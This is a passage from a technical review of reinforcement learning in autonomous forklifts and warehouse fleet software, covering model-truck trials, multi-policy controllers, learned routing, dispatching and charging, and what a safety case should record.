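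Oishi and colleagues transferred the policy to the model truck without further training. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Three people who drove the model by joystick, using the same camera images, succeeded in 50%, 40% and 90% of their attempts. They had only three minutes' practice, so their results show that the task is difficult but not that the policy matches a trained forklift driver. The policy was quicker, taking 6.5 seconds per successful approach compared with 24.5 seconds for the most successful person.

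A separate network decided whether to lift. It was wrong in one of ten attempts, when the forks had entered only one side of the pallet. A wrong decision to lift could make a full-size truck drop its load, so the builder should add a conventional sensor that confirms the position of both forks.

Testing at 1/14 scale is a sensible, cheap way to find such faults. But a full-size truck with the same proportions and materials would weigh about 2,700 times as much, so engineers can learn little from the model about braking distances or the damage a mistake could do.

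### Dividing the job among several policies

*Heterogeneous Multi-Expert Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Goal Tasks in Autonomous Forklifts* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole delivery, from finding the load to stacking it. One policy drives using laser readings, another picks up the load using a camera, and a third places it using its measured position error. A program with explicit rules decides which policy is in control. The policies first imitated a rule-based system, then improved through reinforcement learning.

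All the results come from a simulated warehouse.

| System | Completed deliveries | Collisions | Average placement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 84.2% | 5.8% | 4.1 cm |
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 10.2% | 3.9 cm |
| Reinforcement learning only | 88.1% | 1.5% | 1.8 cm |
| Both, in a fixed sequence | 68.5% | 28.4% | 1.5 cm |
| Both, with the rule-based planner | 94.2% | 2.1% | 1.5 cm |

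The planner made the greatest difference to safety, because it had the truck retry a failed pick-up. Without it, the same kind of learned policies collided in 28.4% of runs because they carried on with the delivery instead. A reviewer can read and test the planner's rules directly, which is a good reason to keep this part of the controller conventional.

Reinforcement learning made the placing more precise. The reward for placing is

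R = λ / (d + ε) + R_success

where d is the remaining error, λ and ε are constants, and R_success is a bonus for finishing. The closer the load is to its target, the more each further millimetre earns. If λ is 1 and ε is 0.01 metres, correcting one millimetre is worth about 0.4 points at an error of 4 cm and 1.7 points at 1.5 cm.

Like Toyota's reward, this one gives the truck points for staying near the target. With the same illustrative constants, holding the load 1.5 cm from its slot earns 40 points per step. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Chen and colleagues used, holding it there forever earns a discounted total of 4,000 points, so the bonus for finishing has to be larger. They do not publish the bonus, but the high completion rate suggests that it was large enough. A safer design would reward only the reduction in error, so that waiting earned nothing.

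Some of the published figures need checking. Chen and colleagues report 500 test runs for each system, but a 2.1% collision rate would mean 10.5 collisions, which is not a whole number. The abstract compares the 94.2% success rate with 62.5% for earlier methods, but the 62.5% figure does not appear in the results. Even if the collision rates are right, the difference between 1.5% and 2.1% is too small to show which system collides less. The 1.5 cm accuracy also depends on the position measurements given to the placing policy, and a real sensor would add error.

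### Unloading without reinforcement learning

Toyota's more recent forklift project uses only imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. In *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading* (Oishi and Ito, 2026), a 1/14-scale forklift takes a pallet from a model lorry and puts it down in a coloured zone named in the operator's written instruction. A vision-language-action model controls the forklift by turning images and text into movements. The training started from a model trained mainly on robot arms.

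Oishi and Ito explain that researchers have mainly used reinforcement learning on forklifts for short skills, such as approaching a pallet. A reward for the whole job would have to cover many stages and branches. Demonstrations avoid this problem, and the team collected 9.38 hours of them in simulation and 0.8 hours on the model truck.

| Training | Successful runs out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Simulated and real demonstrations | 18 |
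| The same, without learning to name the current stage of the job | 7 |
| Real demonstrations only | 9 |
| Simulated demonstrations only | 0 |

Eighteen successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%. The policy trained only on simulated demonstrations failed completely, whereas policies trained only in simulation drove a real truck in the Idealworks trial. Oishi and Ito suspect that their simulated demonstrations were too similar to one another, because a single control program had produced them all.

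Training without a reward removes the risk of reward hacking, but the safety argument still needs most of the same evidence. This policy also reacts slowly, because each command relies on images that are 0.2 to 0.4 seconds old. A full-size truck moving at 1 m/s would travel up to 40 cm in that time.

### A lift with a person on board

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of a Driveable Vertical Mast Lift* (Brescia, Maci and colleagues, 2023) studies a vehicle that carries a worker in a basket on a mast. Although the vehicle is not a goods truck, the study shows how constrained training performs when a mistake could throw somebody off balance. In simulation, the vehicle had to reach a goal, avoid marked hazard areas and keep the mast from swaying.

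The reward is progress towards the goal, minus penalties for sway and for entering a hazard area. As printed, the hazard penalty equals the distance from the area's centre, so a vehicle inside the area can reduce its penalty by driving towards the centre. The penalty should instead grow with depth, for example by using the radius minus the distance from the centre. If the error was also in the code, it may have made the results worse.

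Brescia and colleagues trained eight algorithms with three hazard areas and tested them in a corridor with twenty. All eight entered a hazard at least once. Two standard algorithms without safety constraints earned the most reward during training, but neither kept to the safety limits. Constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep within those limits at every training update, performed best overall. It usually avoided the hazards and drove slowly when it entered one. Another constrained method entered them hundreds of times, at about 3 m/s.

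They also raised the mast by three metres and added 100 kg to the basket, and the best policy caused about as much sway as before. This is useful evidence about comfort, but measuring sway is a poor substitute for testing whether the vehicle tips over. A run-time guard needs particular care here too, because an emergency stop that protects somebody on the floor jolts the worker in the basket.

### Full-size forklifts and commercial use

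Public evidence of reinforcement learning on full-size forklifts is hard to find, though manufacturers may use it without saying so. Researchers have tested full-size autonomous forklifts. *ADAPT* (2025) compared one for construction sites with an operator who had more than 20 years' experience, using pallets whose positions varied by up to about 30 cm and 15°. Oishi and Ito count the ADAPT forklift among systems that use learning to recognise their surroundings but rely on engineers to design how the truck carries out the task. In *ICP-Based Pallet Tracking for Unloading on Inclined Surfaces by Autonomous Forklifts* (2026), a real forklift set pallets down on slopes of about 2° and 4°, tracking each pallet by matching successive measurements of its shape. Under all four test conditions, it withdrew its forks without dragging the pallet.

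These tests set a practical standard for a forklift with learned control, which would have to handle the same slopes and badly placed pallets at full weight. In 2025, Oishi and colleagues listed a full-size test as future work, but Toyota's 2026 project still used the model truck.

The iw.hub is a full-size commercial truck, but its production software remains conventional. Abi Hana and colleagues think the case for learned navigation is strongest where no tuned software exists yet, such as when a fleet adds a new type of robot. In simulation, they trained a policy for a humanoid robot's wheeled base, and the policy reached its goal in 29% to 74% of runs, depending on the building. They propose to compare the engineering effort of learned and conventional navigation on the real machine. A fair comparison would include the work of producing safety evidence, which a new policy needs even if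 its training takes only a few days.

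## Driverless trucks: learned routing, dispatching and charging

A fleet manager is the software that decides which truck fetches which pallet, which route each truck takes and when it charges. Reinforcement learning is easier to use here than in driving, because each truck keeps its own scanner and brakes regardless of what the fleet manager decides. A poor decision usually only lowers throughput, the number of jobs completed in a given time. In *GRAND*, Gaber, Alharbi and colleagues (2025) replaced their learned dispatcher's output with random numbers in a simulated warehouse with 200 robots. The robots completed 20% fewer jobs, but a conventional planner still kept their paths free of collisions.

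Routing becomes difficult when many trucks share the aisles. *HiRAD* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) reports tests in which a conventional search program needed 447 seconds to plan paths for 64 trucks and found none for larger fleets within ten minutes. Trucks can also deadlock, for example when four meet at a crossing and each waits for the next to move. In dispatching, the nearest truck may be a bad choice for a job if it has to drive through a jam. Charging takes trucks out of service, so the fleet manager has to schedule it for times when few orders are waiting.

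A learned policy usually makes only one of these choices, and conventional software turns it into a plan that the trucks can carry out.

### HiRAD: learned directions with fixed rules for speed and spacing

HiRAD divides the floor into square cells, each about the size of a truck. A neural network receives a map of the 10-by-10 block of cells around the truck, along with the direction and distance to its destination. The network then sends the truck to a neighbouring cell or makes it wait. Huang and colleagues trained the network with a single truck on random maps, then used it to direct whole fleets.

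Trucks carry out these choices by following preset speed profiles. A truck that moves one cell from a standstill covers 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 of a cell in successive time steps. On a clear, straight stretch, it accelerates to half a cell per step.

Each truck also has an exclusion zone of five cells, two ahead of it and one each to its left, right and rear. If the two cells ahead of a truck overlap another truck's zone, the truck with lower priority has to stop before entering the other's zone. The faster truck has priority because it needs more room to stop. If the speeds are equal, the truck with fewer obstacles around it has priority.

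Huang and colleagues counted collisions with and without these rules.

| Trucks and map size in cells | All rules | Without priorities | Without exclusion zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 on 40 × 40 | 0 | 4 | 55 |
| 64 on 80 × 80 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| 256 on 80 × 80 | 0 | 22 | 500 |
| 256 on 160 × 160 | 0 | 7 | 268 |
| 1,024 on 160 × 160 | 0 | 255 | 3,937 |

The rules therefore prevent the collisions. The learned policy alone would be poor at preventing them, partly because the penalty for a collision in training was only as large as the penalty for 20 moves.

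HiRAD cut the time until the last truck finished by 45% to 63% on the maps tested, apparently compared with PRIMAL, an earlier learned router and the only other method tested that could handle the largest fleets. PRIMAL's trucks in effect stop at every cell, so they take seven time steps per cell, while a HiRAD truck at full speed takes two. Much of the gain may therefore come from HiRAD's hand-written speed profiles.

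On the smaller of two warehouse maps, a conventional planner designed for that layout did best. However, it needs every truck to keep exactly to a timetable, so one delayed truck forces the whole fleet to halt while the planner starts again. On the larger map, it was slower than the learned routers when 10% of the trucks had problems. Protective stops cause such delays, so a router that decides step by step suits trucks that stop for people.

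#### What the zero collisions depend on

In HiRAD's motion model, a truck at full speed stops within exactly one cell. If a cell is one metre wide and full speed is 1.5 m/s, the truck from the protective-field example needs 1.95 metres to stop. It would overshoot the planned stopping point by almost a metre and use nearly all of the two cells reserved ahead of it. On a wet floor, it could slide beyond them. Huang and colleagues say that engineers can adapt the profiles to a physical truck by measurement, so the spacing rule depends on the accuracy of those measurements.

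The router also has to compute each step before the trucks finish the previous one. With 1,024 trucks, HiRAD took 146 seconds to compute 799 steps, an average of 0.18 seconds per step. If trucks travel at 1.5 m/s and move half a metre per step, each step lasts a third of a second, so the average is fast enough. But the average does not rule out a single slow step, which would leave trucks moving on outdated commands.

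All the experiments were simulations on a server. One of the warehouse layouts came from a real site, but the only obstacles were fixed structures and other trucks. Huang and colleagues conclude that trucks with learned routing "can finally run in practice". Their results make a trial with physical trucks worthwhile, but only such a trial could show that the routing works in practice.

### Dispatching, planning order and deadlock

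GRAND's policy sets the target share of free robots for each region of the warehouse. A conventional optimiser then finds the most efficient way to move robots between regions, and another program matches individual robots with jobs. A separate planner computes the paths.

GRAND achieved a throughput gain of up to 10% and handled fleets of up to 500 robots, but in different tests. Compared with the winner of a 2024 scheduling competition, the gain was about 10% in the two medium-sized tests and 4.3% in the largest. With 200 robots, GRAND completed 20,752 jobs, compared with 18,752 for the competition winner and 19,781 for the best conventional method, which matches all free robots and jobs at once. GRAND's advantage over that method was thus about 5%.

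The learned dispatcher often passed over the nearest robot. Robots took an average of 24 seconds to reach a job, compared with 16 under the competition winner, but then completed it in 71 seconds instead of 89. They got in each other's way less, and the planner had to divert them from their preferred paths 20% fewer times.

In *prioritised planning*, robots plan their paths one after another, and each has to avoid the paths already planned. The result depends heavily on the order, and 120 robots have more than 10¹⁹⁸ possible orders. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose good orders (*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*). The team includes researchers from Symbotic, a warehouse automation company.

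Learned orders raised simulated throughput by an average of 25% over random ones. The gain fell to 6% on one map and 8% on the other when each method used its best number of robots and planning horizon. A warehouse operator should expect a gain closer to these smaller figures, because operators can choose a fleet size that avoids jams.

Some orders leave a robot without a feasible path. A repair program then makes robots wait to avoid collisions. With 120 robots on the more cramped map, this happened in 97% of planning steps, even with learned orders. The repair guarantees that the planned movements are collision-free but not that the robots make progress, so robots could block each other in a loop indefinitely. Zheng and colleagues report that such deadlocks were uncommon in their tests.

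Engineers can prevent deadlocks with one-way aisles, block moves that would cause them, or detect them and send a truck back. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared fixed rules with learned policies in simulation. The learned policies did better in complex, congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained together but later made decisions separately. Where robots had plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computing power. An operator who can widen an aisle may therefore not need a learned policy.

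### Charging and the choice of reward

*Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer, 2025) simulates a paper company's warehouse with 40 trucks and three charging stations, using records of 400,000 real orders. After each job, a policy decides whether the truck should charge and up to what level. The aim is a short service time, measured from an order's arrival to its completion.

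| What the reward measured | Average service time | Average distance per truck |
|---|---|---|
| Average service time | 4,898 s | 164 km |
| Queues of orders | 675 s | 137 km |
| Service time, queues and free trucks | 589 s | 140 km |
| Queues, plus bonuses and penalties for charging decisions | 720 s | 145 km |
| No learning: best simple rule | 702 s | 132 km |

Rewarding exactly what the operator wanted produced by far the worst policy, probably because that reward is an average over all completed orders. After 10,000 orders, a bad decision that delays one order by 100 seconds changes the average by only 0.01 seconds, which makes it hard to learn which decision was bad. The effect of a bad decision on queues appears much sooner.

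An extra rule made any truck with more than half its charge stop charging if orders were waiting and no truck was free. With this rule, the best learned policy took 582 seconds and the best simple strategy took 628, so the advantage of learning fell from 16% to 7%.

The policy with bonuses and penalties was trained with the interruption rule switched on. It outperformed all the alternatives under those conditions, but when the interruption rule was switched off, it did worse than the best simple rule and let the queue of outgoing orders grow to 346, above the limit of 330. Changing a conventional rule can therefore make a learned policy perform worse unless it is retrained.

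At 20% charge, the software removed the option of not charging, so none of the policies could choose to run a battery flat. Removing the option is a better safeguard than adding a penalty to the reward.

### What Amazon uses and what it has simulated

Robots in Amazon's sorting centres carry packages to chutes, each assigned to a destination. A package without an available chute has to go round again. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to reassign chutes every five minutes. An earlier policy, trained on one year's arrival patterns, did worse on patterns from other years, so they trained the new one for the worst of 21 patterns.

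In a simulation, the new policy cut the share of packages that went round again by an average of 80% and raised throughput by 5.6%, both relative to the earlier learned policy. According to Liu and colleagues, Amazon's sorting centres often use conventional methods that react to events as they happen.

Other research on these decisions also relies on simulators. Zhang, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) built one to study how chute assignments interact with robots' jobs and paths (*Destination-to-Chutes Task Mapping Optimization for Multi-Robot Coordination in Robotic Sorting Systems*). *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) tests the assignment of storage bins in a simulator without low-level physical detail.

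Amazon's best-known fleet software, DeepFleet, is closer to production but is not reinforcement learning. In 2025, Amazon announced that DeepFleet would coordinate its fleet of a million robots and improve their travel time by 10%, which Digital Commerce 360 (2025) described as an estimate. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes networks that learned from production data to predict how robots will move. Over 60 seconds, the best network predicted the share of time lost to congestion with an error of 3.4%. The paper presents routing as a future application and mentions reinforcement learning only as one way to adapt such networks. Neither publication reports a measured 10% gain from a working site.

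### How fleet decisions affect people

The fleet manager affects safety wherever trucks and people share a floor, because it decides how often they meet. A truck is designed to stop for a person whatever job it is doing, but no protective stop works every time, so more encounters mean more chances for a stop to fail. On a floor closed to people, the fleet manager has almost no effect on safety.

Retraining the router can make protection failures more frequent even if the trucks stay the same. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips an hour, 5% of them pass the packing area, and half of those meet a person there. That makes 25 meetings an hour. If the retrained router sends 20% of trips that way, the number rises to 100. If the protection fails in one meeting in a million, the average time between failures drops from 40,000 hours to 10,000.

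The rewards described above count completed jobs, distances, queues or collisions between trucks, but not meetings with people, so they do not train a policy to avoid such meetings. A router that looks for aisles with little truck traffic may even choose those that staff use most, because trucks have so far kept out of them. Charging can also give people more traffic to avoid, since the best charging policy without the interruption rule made each truck drive 6% farther than the best simple rule did.

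Routing also affects braking, since a hard stop in a busy aisle may make the trucks behind brake too. Better coordination should reduce this. GRAND had 20% fewer diversions on a simulated grid, which is encouraging, but diversions don't measure braking. A learned fleet manager belongs at level C in the classification scheme for TR 5469, for the same reason a driving policy does.

Escape routes need separate attention because a stationary truck can be a hazard. Ten trucks deadlocked outside a fire door could trap people in a fire, even though each truck is in its own safe state. A queue for the charging stations can also block the door.

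Using fewer robots can improve both safety and throughput. On Zheng and colleagues' more cramped map, increasing the fleet from 100 to 120 robots reduced total throughput by 12%, so running the smaller fleet would mean less traffic and more completed jobs.

The safety case should therefore cover the fleet manager as well as the trucks, and record at least the following:

| Fleet decision | Possible effect on people | What to record |
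|---|---|---|
| Routes | More trips through areas where people work | Meetings with people per hour in each area |
| Right of way and spacing | More hard braking and shifted loads | Hard stops per 100 km, and the measured stopping distances behind the spacing rule |
| Job assignment | Too many trucks in one area | The highest number of trucks in each area |
| Deadlock handling | Blocked escape routes | The longest time a truck stood in one, and who can clear it |
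| Charging | Extra journeys and queues | Distance per truck, and the length and position of queues |

Some limits should not depend on the policy. Conventional software can close areas to trucks, forbid waiting in escape routes, cap the number of trucks in an area and stop a truck whose next command arrives late. The manufacturer can test these limits as Gaber and colleagues tested their dispatcher, by replacing the policy with random choices and checking that every limit still holds. A policy trained to break the limits would be a harder test. If the limits hold in both tests, the manufacturer mainly needs to remeasure the rates in the table after retraining the router.
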